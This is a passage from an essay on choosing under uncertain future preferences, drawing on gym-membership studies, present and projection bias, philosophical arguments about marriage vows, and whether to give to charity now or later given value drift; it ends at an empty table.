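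DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health club users at a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month. The average forecast was 9.5 visits, whereas the New England members went 4.2 times a month. Someone who goes 9.5 times should pay the flat fee, so forecasts like these would explain the members' choice. However, the forecasts and the visits came from different people, which weakens the comparison. Perhaps Californians exercise more, although average attendance in New England was below five visits a month for men and women of every age group at nearly every club.

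The interviewers also asked the same 48 people to imagine that they expected to go five times a month. Passes would then cost $50 a month and the flat fee $70. Thirty chose the passes and eighteen chose the flat fee. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these suggest that some people choose a flat fee for reasons other than a mistaken forecast.

### Other reasons to pay a flat fee

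Members may have chosen the monthly contract because they dislike unpredictable bills, but the sums are small for that. They may also have wanted to avoid the nuisance of buying passes, but this meant filling in a short form, and they would have to value those few minutes at more than $70. Staff may also have talked them into the contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier can't rule this out, but they found 1,566 members who chose the monthly contract even though their health insurer had told them they could either pay $6 a visit or get a discount on a flat fee. These members paid an average of $10.31 a visit.

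Members may also have chosen the flat fee to make themselves go more often. Each visit is free once a member has paid the fee, which could help someone who expects to feel reluctant. Suppose a woman would go twice a month at $10 a visit, but four times a month with a $70 flat fee. She would pay $50 more for two extra visits. Given her preferences when she signs up, the membership is worthwhile if each extra visit is worth at least $25 to her after allowing for the effort.

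DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain the high price per visit, but it doesn't explain how long members took to cancel. On average, members waited more than two full months after their last visit, paying $187 in fees for that time. A fifth of them waited at least four months. Someone who foresees her own procrastination has a reason not to wait, and DellaVigna and Malmendier estimate that she would take about five days. A two-month delay better fits someone who believes every day that she will cancel tomorrow. Monthly members had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled more than a year later.

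Forgetfulness could also explain the late cancellations, but not why people overpaid from the start. Another possible explanation is that people join when they are most enthusiastic and their enthusiasm then fades, which is a preference change in the ordinary sense. But this explains why they chose memberships only if they were too confident that their enthusiasm would last, because people who knew it would fade would have bought passes.

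Perhaps some members hoped that regular visits would give them a taste for exercise, in which case signing up would itself raise p. *Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) gives this hope some support. The study paid people to go to a gym a number of times in one month, and they went more often after the payments stopped. The whole increase came from people who had not gone regularly before. Free entry seems to build the habit less well than cash, since average attendance among the monthly members in New England fell from 5.5 visits in the second month to 4.3 in the sixth.

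DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that members were probably overconfident about either their self-control or how efficiently they would get things done. Only the first need involve a change in preferences. A woman who plans to exercise on Tuesday, and on Tuesday would rather watch television, has changed her preference at least for the evening. If she still wants to exercise but is stuck at work, she has only misjudged how much time she would have. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) starts from the observation that people tend to underestimate the work a task involves. She might also want to go, have the time, and still not go, like Professor Procrastinate.

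All three women could end up making four visits a month, so it's impossible to tell them apart from their attendance records. They don't need to know which one they are to choose a contract, because the bill depends only on how often they go. But the records are evidence about whether people do what they planned, and people may do that much less often than they keep the same preferences.

### Asking people what they will do

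Records of what people did also leave out what they had planned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, point out that nobody can observe an abandoned plan in a person's choices. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes someone whose preference will reverse as the date approaches, as in the example of the apples. Today they would rather wait two weeks for $110 than get $100 next week, but next week they will take the $100.

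A naive person is surprised by this and a sophisticated person expected it, but both end up with $100 next week, so the only way to tell them apart is to ask for their predictions beforehand.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people transcribe blurry Greek letters over seven weeks. At various wages, participants chose how many tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when they had to start at once than when the work was for any later date. Economists describe this present bias with a number called β, by which people multiply the value of everything after today, on top of ordinary discounting. Here β was 0.83, compared with 1 for someone with no present bias.

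If the participants had understood their own bias, they would have predicted the drop. According to an abstract of the paper on Rabin's website, they understood only 9–18% of it. That means their β was 0.83, but they expected it to be about 0.97 or 0.98.

This is better evidence about preferences than a gym's records, because the task was the same each week and the researchers compared each person's predictions with that person's own choices. But it concerns a narrow kind of preference change. Someone who wants to transcribe fewer lines today than they predicted last week hasn't changed their values. They may even have the same β every day of their life, so in one sense their preferences are stable, although their ranking of work and rest reverses whenever the work comes due.

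The size of the bias also depends on what people are choosing. Reddinger (2025) had workers choose how to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or just before the work began. Their present bias was greater when the consequence was certain. Part of the appeal of an immediate reward may therefore be its certainty, since there is usually some chance that something will interfere with a plan. *Choice Misprediction*, a registered variation on the Greek transcription study, is designed to record whether people's predictions become more accurate from one session to the next, and why participants think their predictions might be wrong.

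### Forecasts and commitment at one gym

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) avoided the main weakness of the shopping mall survey by collecting forecasts and attendance from the same people. The researchers asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest how often they would go in the next four weeks. On average, members predicted 11.5 visits, and those who received no payment made 7.2. They predicted 17.7 visits if they earned $7 a visit, and those offered that sum made 13.3. Members were right that the money would add about six visits, but they overestimated their attendance by more than four visits in both cases.

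The members had some idea of their weakness. They expected to go about 13 times if they were paid $1 a visit, which would earn them $13, yet on average they valued the offer at $18.30. Presumably they would give up the extra $5 or so because they thought the payment would help get them to the gym. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the members had a β of 0.55 and believed it was 0.84, so they understood about a third of their bias. The Greek transcribers understood much less of theirs, though their bias was also smaller.

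Carrera and colleagues calculate from the offers of more than $1 that members would pay about $1.78 to make their later selves go one more time. This is far less than the $25 a visit that would justify a $70 flat fee as encouragement in the example above. The comparison is rough, since these were different people at a different gym, but it makes the Ulysses explanation of the New England contracts less convincing.

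Many of the Midwestern members nevertheless chose to bind themselves. Carrera and colleagues offered them either $80 with no conditions or $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the four weeks. The condition could only lose them money, so people who accept it are usually thought to want to put pressure on their later selves. With a target of 12 visits, 49% of the members accepted the condition, compared with 64% for 8 visits and 32% for 16.

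But Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and about three in ten members accepted those contracts too. Nearly half of the people who accepted a contract to reach a given number of visits also accepted one to stay below that number. No one trying to control their later self would want both. Almost no participants failed the attention checks, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Carrera and colleagues think people misjudge what such an offer is worth, and perhaps feel some pressure to accept it.

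The contract for 12 visits added an average of 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it, but 35% of those who took such contracts missed their target. At that rate, a member who accepts one loses an average of $28. To make up for that loss, each of the 3.5 extra visits has to be worth about $8 more than the effort it takes. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the contract ended up nearly $19 worse off on average. Choosing to bind oneself is therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge, and a badly chosen penalty can do more harm than the temptation it is meant to prevent.

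### Projecting today's mood onto next week

Present bias is only one source of bad forecasts. Another is *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked roughly 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. They asked some workers just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and told them that the snack would arrive at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage who chose something unhealthy, such as chocolate, over fruit.

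| | Snack arrives when they will be hungry | Snack arrives when they will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Hungry people want chocolate more, so it makes sense that the choice depended on how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. But how hungry they were a week earlier also moved the figures by about 20 percentage points, though it shouldn't matter.

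George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a formula for this bias in 2003. It treats a person's forecast of how much they will like something as a weighted average of how much they will actually like it and how much they would like it in their present state, with weight α on the present state. If α is 0, the forecast is correct, and if α is 1, the person forecasts as if their present state will last. Judging by the sizes of the two effects in the table, the office workers had an α of about a third.

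The formula can be applied to the sailor's calculation, if we suppose that she wants to judge the boat by the tastes she will have when she owns it. If her tastes change, the boat will be worth L, but she imagines it as worth αG + (1 − α)L. Putting this into the expected utility of buying gives the same answer as if her persistence credence were

p + α(1 − p)

If p is 0.5 and α is 0.4, she chooses as though p were 0.7. Even if she is right about the chance that her tastes will change, she can be wrong about what it will be like when they do. She would take the $70 flat fee at a gym when she should have bought passes.

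Augenblick and Rabin found projection bias too. Participants chose to do 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just finished some transcription than when they chose before working. Tiredness may partly offset people's optimism, so it might be sensible for them to choose a gym membership after a long day at work, when they feel much as they will when deciding whether to go in the evening.

### The end of history

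In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next one. Quoidbach and his colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people seemed to think they had only just become the person they would always be.

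People in a smaller study said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert the following week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

If people underestimate change this much, the sailor should lower her p. But the main comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. It also compares a prediction with something that has already happened, and the two can differ even when nobody has made a mistake.

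Suppose a woman scores 5 out of 7 for sociability and is equally likely to score 4 or 6 in ten years. If she is asked to fill in the questionnaire as her future self, she would sensibly write 5, because it is midway between 4 and 6 and she doesn't know which way she will move. Ten years later, she and everyone like her will report a change of one point. They will all seem to have expected to stay the same, although they may all have been certain that they would change.

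Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. If someone has a 60% chance of keeping each of five favourites, such as a food or a band, her best answer to "Will it still be your favourite?" is yes every time. She would seem to predict no changes, although she should expect two. To measure her persistence credence, researchers would have to ask her how likely each favourite is to last, then ask her again ten years later what her favourites are. Until someone does this on a large scale, the finding gives the sailor good reason to be suspicious of her confidence but doesn't show how much she should lower it.

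### Correcting a forecast by other people's record

An average error is hard to apply to one person. The Midwestern gym members overestimated by about four visits in four weeks, but someone who expects to go three times can't subtract four from her forecast. The forecasts were also somewhat informative, since people who predicted more visits tended to make more. In New England, one in five of the members who paid full price for the monthly contract got their money's worth. If these members had all lowered their forecasts by the average error, some would have chosen the wrong contract.

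A better method is to check how often equally confident people succeeded. Suppose a new member gives herself a 90% chance of continuing to go nine times a month. If 200 earlier members said the same when they joined, and 80 of them kept it up, she should start from 40%. Her confidence, like the potential addict's determination, is no reason to go higher, because all 200 shared it. But if she gives herself a 50% chance, and 70% of the people who said 50% succeeded, she should be more confident.

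Gyms rarely collect such figures, but a member can start with the success rate of people who were confident enough to sign the same contract. In the New England clubs, a fifth of them went often enough to justify it, which is odds of 1 to 4. The $70 fee in the original example requires odds of 3 to 2, so her evidence must be six times as common among people who went often enough as among those who didn't. An $85 fee requires odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must be 36 times as common. Having gone to another gym nine times a month for the past year could well be enough for the $70 fee, but having bought new running shoes almost certainly isn't.

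She also has to decide who counts as similar. A narrower group is more like her but contains fewer people. If she looks only at five friends who were as keen as she is when they joined, whether one of them kept going changes the figure by 20 percentage points.

People don't seem to make this correction unprompted, and even seeing their own record may not lead them to make it. The members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment had made an average of 6.9 visits in the four weeks before it began. A forecast of the same number for the next four weeks would have been very close to the 7.2 visits that the unpaid members made. In the first round of the experiment, the researchers showed half of the participants a graph of their visits over the past 20 weeks, but this had no effect on their forecasts.

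In later rounds the researchers also asked people to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. The forecasts fell but were still too high. The share of their present bias that people understood rose from 30% to 49%, while the bias itself stayed the same. The researchers added the exercise and the warning together, so it isn't clear which made the difference. People who received this information were also less likely to accept a contract to go more often, probably because they saw that they might miss the target and lose the $80.

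A new member with no attendance record can make one by buying passes for a few months. If she goes nine times a month, passes cost her $20 a month more than the flat fee, and if she goes four times, they save her $30. She shouldn't rely too heavily on the first few weeks, because new members go most often then.

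## Marriage vows and the chance that love ends

A gym member who overestimates her future enthusiasm loses a few hundred dollars, but a couple who marry are relying on their feelings for each other to last for life. At most Western weddings, they also promise to stay together. Moller (2003), in *An Argument against Marriage*, asks whether anyone can be sure enough that their feelings will last for marrying to be sensible.

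### The bachelor's argument

Moller argues that marrying is a mistake for most people who marry. He reasons that most people would dread being married to someone if the love between them had gone, and that the love a couple feel on their wedding day may well not last, so people who marry run a serious risk of ending up in a situation they dread. He calls this the Bachelor's Argument.

The dread in the first premise includes dread of a marriage that begins with love and later loses it. Suppose a reliable clairvoyant tells a woman that she and the man she adores will feel nothing for each other within a few years. She would presumably reconsider marrying him, even though they would love each other at the wedding. She probably wouldn't mind if the clairvoyant said their love would mellow into loyalty after sixty happy years. Moller leaves out people who marry for money or diplomacy, and couples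 who never promise to stay together for good.

Moller defends the second premise without appealing to the fact that passion fades. By love he means feeling affection for someone, wanting to spend time with them and missing them when they are away. These are largely preferences, so here the persistence credence p is the credence that both partners will keep them.

His main evidence that love often ends is the divorce rate. Where couples can divorce without proving abuse or adultery, he writes, the rate is typically over 40% and often over 50%. So a couple with no special reason to think they are different can't be "reasonably sure" that they won't end up committed to someone they don't love.

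The philosopher Susan Mendus argued in 1984 that a wedding vow expresses a present intention to stay permanently rather than a prediction, so divorce statistics can't make it false. Moller replies that even a firm intention can go unfulfilled. As a child he firmly intended never to kiss a girl. If he had looked at the adults around him, most of whom had presumably once felt the same, he would have had good reason to expect to change his mind.

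That seems right, but it only shows that couples should take the risk of failure seriously. Moller gives no figure for what counts as reasonably sure, and how sure a couple need to be depends on the stakes, as it did for the sailor.

### What divorce rates measure

Moller's figures may be a little high, at least for the United States. Liberman reports in *For Better or for Worse* that most estimates put the chance that an American marriage will end in divorce between 30% and 50%, and that demographers disagree about the exact rate and how far it has fallen since 1980.

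Comparing a year's divorces with the same year's weddings is misleading because they involve different couples. Suppose 200 couples used to marry in a town each year and 100 do now. If a quarter of the earlier marriages end in divorce, the town may see 50 divorces a year alongside 100 weddings, which makes it look as if half of all marriages fail. To find a couple's real chance of divorce, researchers have to follow the people who married in a given year. This takes decades, so the complete results describe an earlier generation's marriages.

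Even an accurate divorce rate would be a poor measure of how often love ends. Some couples stay together for the children, for money or because of their religion after they have stopped loving each other. Others divorce while they still love each other, perhaps because only one of them wants children. Moller admits that such statistics are "treacherous" and presumes that the errors roughly cancel out, but he gives no evidence that they do. Suppose that 40 of every 100 couples divorce, and that 5 of those 40 still love each other. If 15 of the 60 couples who stay married no longer do, then love has ended in 50 of the 100 marriages, and estimating p from the divorce rate gives 0.6 when it should be 0.5. Liberman also suspects that counting lasting marriages overstates success, because many spouses stay together after their love has faded or one of them has been unfaithful.

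### Whose record counts

Landau (2004), in *An Argument for Marriage*, objects that Moller gives everyone the same chance of failure. The overall rate includes people who marry very young, barely know each other, mistake sexual excitement for love, or are irresponsible or lazy. These people face worse odds than Moller says, and everyone else faces better odds. Landau thinks some of the higher-risk people perhaps shouldn't marry.

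The difference could be large. Suppose 50 of 100 marriages fail, and 40 of the couples belong to groups with an 80% failure rate. Those 40 couples account for 32 of the failures. The other 60 account for 18, so their failure rate is 30% and their p should start at 0.7.

But a couple have to know which group they are in. They can check their ages and how long they have known each other, but it is much harder to check whether they are mistaking infatuation for love, because people who make this mistake don't know it. Their conviction is hardly any evidence, since nearly every couple shares it. Liberman accepts Landau's point and adds that people with lower incomes divorce more often, but she says even couples outside the risky groups shouldn't be "anywhere close to certain."

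Many couples seem certain anyway that they will stay married. In 1993 Lynn Baker and Robert Emery published a survey of marriage licence applicants. The median applicant estimated that half of American couples would divorce, about what experts then believed, but put their own chance of divorce at zero.

Zero can't be the right figure for the group, whatever reasons individual members have for optimism. Still, the survey may exaggerate how deluded the applicants were. Someone about to marry may take "How likely are you to divorce?" as a question about loyalty and feel that answering "about 20%" would be a small betrayal. In that case, the zero is closer to Mendus's expression of intent than to a forecast. It does harm if the couple then use it as a forecast, for instance by not thinking about how a divorce would affect them.

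### How sure a couple need to be

Suppose a woman considering marriage values a marriage in which love lasts at 100 and staying single at 20. The threshold formula from the sailor's case then gives how confident she must be that love will last for marrying to be the better choice, depending on how she values a failed marriage.

| If love ends | Value | Credence needed that both will go on loving | Credence needed for each partner, if independent |
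|---|---|---|---|
| They part on tolerable terms | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| They part after a bitter few years | −60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| They can't part | −200 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The last column matters because both people's love has to last. If she is 80% sure of her own feelings and 80% sure of his, and the two are independent, her credence that both will last is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. She could be reasonably sure of herself and of him, and still give the marriage odds of less than two to one. At 0.64, she should marry if a failure would be worth −60, since marrying then has an expected value of 42.4. If she could never leave, marrying would have an expected value of −8, and she should stay single.

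Whether her love lasts probably isn't independent of whether his does, since people find it easier to go on loving someone who loves them back. If she thinks his love is 90% likely to last provided hers does, the probability that both last rises to 0.72. It can't go above 0.8, because that is the probability she gives to her own love lasting.

So even if Moller is right that she isn't reasonably sure, he can be wrong that she shouldn't marry. If leaving the marriage would be tolerable, she should marry even if she thinks the love will probably end. Landau makes a similar point about "worthwhile failures." Twenty loving years followed by an amicable divorce may be well worth having, unlike three miserable years and a fight over the house. If half of the possible failures are worth 40 and half are worth −60, a failure is worth −10 on average and the threshold is about 0.27. If they were all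 worth 40, she would do better to marry at any credence, because even a failed marriage would be better than staying single.

Landau also points out that people differ in how much they mind being alone. Someone who finds life without a stable relationship very painful might value staying single at −20. If a failed marriage is worth −60, that person needs a credence of only 0.25. Someone who enjoys living alone and values it at 60 needs a credence of 0.75. He adds that some people find it easier than others to devote time and attention to another person, which presumably affects both their chances of having a good marriage and what it would be worth to them.

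Moller more or less concedes all this at the end of his paper, where he says he has no argument that the risk is too great for a rational person to accept. Instead, he offers a thought experiment in which the gods invite someone to open one of two doors. Behind one is a person the player will love for life, and behind the other is a person the player feels nothing for. The player will be married to whoever is behind the chosen door and asked to commit permanently, but may decline to play. We can add good and bad doors until the odds match those of a real marriage.

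In the game the bad marriage starts today, so people can't discount it for being far off. The woman can therefore use the game to find out how bad she thinks a loveless marriage is. If she would play only when at least 80 doors in 100 were good, and her other two values are right, she values a bad door at −300. But she shouldn't use that number to decide about a real marriage. Moller notes that real marriages that fail often include years of happiness, which the people behind the bad doors don't offer.

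### Whether one can simply leave

Someone might answer Moller that they will get a divorce if love ends. He replies that a person could just as well defend taking out a loan they might not repay by saying that they can always default. A morally serious person doesn't make a promise on the understanding that they will break it when it becomes inconvenient.

Perhaps, though, a spouse whose love has ended does nothing wrong by leaving. Moller considers this possibility and looks for other promises that work the same way. A man may miss a dinner he promised to attend if his wife goes into labour, because he then has a stronger reason to be elsewhere. He needn't wash a friend's car once the friend no longer wants it washed, because the friend has released him. Neither case explains why a wife would be free to leave a husband who still loves her. But suppose a teacher promises to meet his students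 on Thursday and the university then cancels the course. He has no stronger reason to be elsewhere, and the students may still want him to come, yet he seems to have no obligation to go because his promise depended on an assumption that turned out to be false.

Moller can't say exactly which false assumptions release someone from a promise. Someone who borrows a car in exchange for a payment next week still has to pay if they find they didn't need it. Moller thinks marriage may be more like the cancelled course, because the couple made their promises on the assumption that they would go on loving each other. He imagines a husband who reminds his wife that, whatever she now feels, she promised to stay, and few people would think this settles whether she should.

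The suggestion saves the person who leaves from blame, but it creates other problems for the vow. If the teacher knew that the university might cancel the course, it would be strange for him to promise flatly to come on Thursday. He would say that he'll be there if the class goes ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marriage and Domestic Partnership* (2009) raises the same difficulty for reading a hidden condition into wedding vows, since people normally state the conditions of a promise. Moller also wonders what such a vow could achieve, since a couple don't want to part while they love each other, and the vow no longer binds once one of them stops.

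He therefore leaves the couple with three options. They can make a binding vow and intend to keep it whatever happens, which is imprudent. They can make the same binding vow without that intention, which is dishonest. Or they can make a vow that lapses if their love ends, which is pointless.

The charge that marriage vows are pointless is the easiest to resist, because it assumes that people who love each other don't leave, and some do. Moller considers the reply that a vow helps people through periods of doubt. He imagines Calpurnia, who is confused about whether she still loves her husband. If she does, she doesn't need the vow, and if she doesn't, the vow has no force, so he can't see how it could matter when she is unsure. He agrees that she should hesitate, but only because relationships are easier to break than to mend. Liberman describes Jill, who loves Jackie and thinks she may one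 day get an offer from a more prestigious university in a remote place where Jackie couldn't find work. If the offer comes, Jill could leave someone she still loves, and her promise to stay might well make a difference.

### A promise to do what keeps love alive

Landau thinks a vow is also useful on ordinary days. On his account, people who marry declare that they love each other now and promise to do the things that tend to help love last, like supporting each other, sharing their hopes, making time to enjoy themselves together and not having affairs. Nobody can decide to feel love, but people often influence their feelings indirectly. For example, someone who is furious with a neighbour may wait until the next day to talk to him, to avoid getting angrier.

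This vow has a purpose because people who love each other often neglect to do these things. They get lazy or distracted, or have a bad month at work. Similarly, people who want to lose weight don't automatically eat less, and they find it helpful to commit to a diet. Landau's vow is meant to help with weakness of will, as in Professor Procrastinate's case, and so to help love last.

Landau's vow to work at the relationship lets a couple stop if love is clearly dead, and not just at a low point. Moller (2005), in *The Marriage Commitment*, replies that working at a relationship makes sense only while there is a relationship to work at, so it can't be a reason to continue one that has ended. Landau had already granted most of this, but the reply shows that his vow is a much weaker promise than the traditional one, because it doesn't protect a person whose spouse has fallen out of love.

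Other critics doubt that this is what couples promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what people promise depends on what they intend, and most spouses presumably don't intend to promise mere behaviour. Landau accepts that most people have only a vague idea of what they are promising, and recommends his version as an improvement. A couple who have read him could presumably adopt it.

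It is harder to say whether the acts work. Gheaus, in *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, thinks commitment may save a relationship but is unlikely to save romantic love, because it keeps people in the shared routines that wear such love down. She also thinks people would rather their partner loved them spontaneously than out of commitment. This is a better objection to a vow to stay than to Landau's vow, since a vow to make time for each other might well interrupt the routine. Also, the love Moller has in mind is mostly affection and wanting to be together, which may survive routine better than romance does.

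Landau's evidence for the effect of these acts comes from everyday experience. An example shows how big an effect a couple would need. Suppose the woman could also live with her partner without marrying him, and that this is worth 90 to her if their love lasts and −20 if it doesn't, because they could part more easily. At a credence of 0.64, living together is worth 50.4 and marrying is worth 42.4, so they shouldn't marry. But if making the vow would lead them to treat each other better, and so raise the chance to 0.69, the two options would be equal, and any higher chance would favour marriage. Five percentage points seems a small improvement, but the couple can't find out whether a vow achieves it by comparing married couples with unmarried ones, since those who choose to marry may already have been more devoted.

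A couple who could influence their feelings directly would not need such indirect methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg's proposal that couples might one day take drugs that release bonding hormones such as oxytocin. The entry notes worries about whether such love would be authentic and about how an abusive partner might use the drugs. Apart from such worries, according to the entry, it is hard to say how the drugs would differ morally from romantic dinners, except that they would be more likely to work.

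### Believing a promise against the evidence

Whether a couple can sincerely vow to stay together is a separate question from whether marrying is prudent, and the answers can differ. A woman with a credence of 0.64 and a tolerable exit is well above her threshold for marrying, but she may feel that she can't sincerely promise her partner a lifetime on those odds. A man who loves living alone (worth 90 to him) and couldn't leave a failed marriage would need a credence of about 0.97 for marrying to be prudent. If his credence is 0.95, he shouldn't marry, even though he can make the vow sincerely.

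Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, describes a woman standing in front of a justice of the peace, about to promise to spend her life with someone. She knows the divorce rates and has no reason to think that she is different from other brides. Her promise is sincere only if she believes that she will keep it, but that belief would go against the evidence.

He argues that a sincere promise requires belief. "I promise to stay" makes the same promise as "I will stay, I promise," which includes the statement "I will stay," and nobody can sincerely state what they don't believe. A fairly high credence isn't enough for a sincere statement. If a friend's train has a 0.66 chance of being on time, we can sincerely say that she will probably be on time, but not that she will be. A promise surely needs at least as much confidence as a statement, so a credence of 0.66 that one will stay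 is too low.

Marušić argues in *Promising to Try* (2015) that promising only to try wouldn't help her. If trying requires her to resist the temptation to leave, she is still promising something she has evidence she may not do. If it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself to anything.

She might also say that she knows what she will do because it is her decision. Someone who wonders whether they will go to the park this afternoon comes to know by thinking about whether they want to go, not by studying their past behaviour. Marušić accepts that people often learn what they will do in this way, but thinks that contrary evidence can undermine such knowledge. If a person works out a sum and then hears that an equally good mathematician got a different answer, they no longer know the result, even if they were right.

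An *evidentialist*, who thinks that evidence alone should determine what people believe, would tell her not to make the promise. Marušić attributes something close to this view to David Velleman, who writes that people may not make a promise if they would still have no grounds to expect that they will keep it. Marušić calls the evidentialist's answer the most plausible at first sight, but he rejects it because our most important promises are often to do things that are hard, and evidentialism would rule out many of them.

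He himself thinks she should believe she will stay, provided that it is rational for her to promise it. He argues that when an action is up to us, practical reasons should settle what we believe about it. The bride can go by her reasons for staying, while an outsider like the wedding photographer has to go by the statistics. In the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, he explains that a thing can be very hard to do and still be entirely up to us, because a person who gives in to temptation does so freely.

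This fits people's reluctance to hear a bride give odds on her own fidelity. But it covers only part of a marriage. She can decide whether to stay, but she mostly can't decide whether she goes on loving her husband, and she can't decide at all whether he stays. Even if she sets the probability that she will stay to 1, her credence that he will is still 0.8, so the probability that both stay can't be higher than 0.8.

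The view would also be dangerous if people used such beliefs to decide what risks to take. The potential addict, for example, has excellent reasons to stop after one dose, so she would take the drug with confidence. Marušić can reply that it isn't rational for her to decide on that plan in the first place, but it is hard to see how anyone could work out when such a decision is rational without considering how likely it is to fail. He seems to allow for this in a later book, where, as Liberman reports, he says that people may rationally resolve to do many things they couldn't rationally promise, because breaking a promise wrongs someone.

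### Doubts about oneself and doubts about circumstances

Liberman thinks that even if Marušić is right about belief, a couple must still explain how they can bind themselves to something that may become unbearable. Her answer depends on why they are unsure.

Some doubts are about circumstances. A woman may fear that her husband will become abusive, or that he will decide he doesn't want children although she can't imagine life without them. If either happened, she would no longer have to keep her promise, just as someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch needn't turn up if the restaurant has burned down. She can promise with full commitment as long as she tells him about the risks she foresees.

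Other doubts are about oneself. When Jill wonders whether she would turn down the prestigious job, she suspects that she might break her promise even though nothing would excuse her from it. Liberman says that Jill shouldn't promise to stay, because either she isn't committed enough or she is being unrealistic about herself.

The distinction helps separate prudence from sincerity. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that something will excuse her from the promise, and a 10% chance that she will leave out of weakness. She has to count all 30% when deciding whether marriage is a good bet, but she should worry mostly about the 10% when deciding whether she can honestly make the vow. Liberman doesn't say how small the chance of leaving out of weakness has to be, but hardly any honest person could make a vow if any doubt about their own resolve ruled it out.

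Fading love is also hard to classify, because it isn't weakness of will and isn't quite like a restaurant burning down. Liberman says that being miserable with an unsupportive spouse can excuse a person from the promise, but that disliking how the spouse loads the dishwasher can't. Most marriages in which love has quietly gone fall between these two cases.

Brake argues in *Is Divorce Promise-Breaking?* that vows to love are not promises, which would avoid the difficulty. She reasons that few people think divorce is a serious wrong, though breaking a promise is one, and that accepting hardship as an excuse would release people from far too many promises. Liberman describes Brake's example of Marcel, who promises Albertine a yacht and then realises that paying for it will stop him from ever seeing Venice, but still owes it to her. Liberman agrees that he owes it, but only because missing Venice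 isn't serious enough. If keeping the promise meant giving up his career or the chance to have children, she thinks he could break it, and she thinks spouses can leave for equally serious reasons.

Liberman distinguishes a vow, which is a private and unconditional resolution, from the promise to one's partner. A politician swears to uphold the Constitution without exception, but only while she is in office. Liberman thinks spouses can likewise vow to be faithful and loving no matter what, for as long as they are married. Such a vow is rational only if they can get divorced. A vow to stay until death without exception is irrational, because it ignores the possibility that they will come to value other things.

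The thresholds support her view. Being able to leave raises the value of a failed marriage from −200 to −60, which lowers the credence a couple needs from 0.73 to 0.5. An easy exit may also make love less likely to last, since, as Moller mentions, some couples might rediscover their feelings if they had to wait for a divorce. But the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. A marriage with no exit and a 0.8 chance of lasting love is worth 40, and adding an exit would have to lower that chance to 0.625 to bring the value back down to 40.

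Liberman suggests that people who doubt themselves either promise less or make their promise harder to break. Jill could promise to stay unless she gets a job somewhere that Jackie won't move to. Someone with a history of cheating could delete their dating app and let their spouse set the password for reinstalling it. Liberman admits that a conditional vow may not sound very romantic. She also allows that some people may be unable to commit fully unless they believe the marriage is for life. For them, she says, an irrational vow might be the best choice overall.

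## Giving now or later when altruistic values may fade

*Value drift* is a gradual change in a person's values. People who try to do good with their money or careers mostly use the term for a loss of altruistic motivation. It matters a great deal to anyone thinking of giving later, because if they stop caring about strangers, the people they had planned to help will go without. The would-be giver may never feel any loss, unlike a couple who fall out of love and have to live with the result of their vows.

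Suppose a woman of twenty-five has $10,000 that she wants to give to charity. She can give it today, or invest it at 5% a year and give it in five years, when it will have grown to $12,763. Assume that a dollar will do as much good then as now, and that she will keep the money if her values change. With a persistence credence of p, she can expect to give 12,763p by waiting. That is more than $10,000 when

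p > 1/1.05⁵ ≈ 0.78

At a credence of 0.5 she can expect to give $6,381, or about 64% of what the charity would get today.

If she waits longer, the money grows more and the threshold falls to 0.61 for ten years and 0.38 for twenty, but her values have more time to change. If her chance of drifting is d every year, each year of waiting multiplies the expected gift by 1.05(1 − d). So waiting increases the expected gift if d is below about 4.8% and reduces it if d is higher, however long she waits.

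The threshold also depends on the two assumptions. If she expects to learn enough about charities to make each dollar do 50% more good, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.52. If she would still give away a fifth of the money even if her values changed, it falls from 0.78 to 0.73.

### Money she can't take back

She could also pay the money into a donor-advised fund, which invests it until she recommends a charity to receive it. She can't take the money back. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) recommends these funds to people who want to give but don't yet know where. His readers mentioned drawbacks, including large minimum deposits and a limited choice of investments.

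Suppose that charges reduce her return to 4%, so that the fund holds $12,167 after five years. If that money would do the same good whether or not her values had changed, the fund would beat giving now at any value of p, and would beat her own savings account whenever p was below 0.95. As in the case of the potential addict's clinic, she would be paying to bind herself, here about $600.

But her later self still picks the charity. If she stops caring about the global poor, she may send the money to her old school. The table assumes that, by her present values, a gift from her changed self would do half as much good per dollar.

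| Persistence credence (p) | Give now | Invest it herself | Use the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
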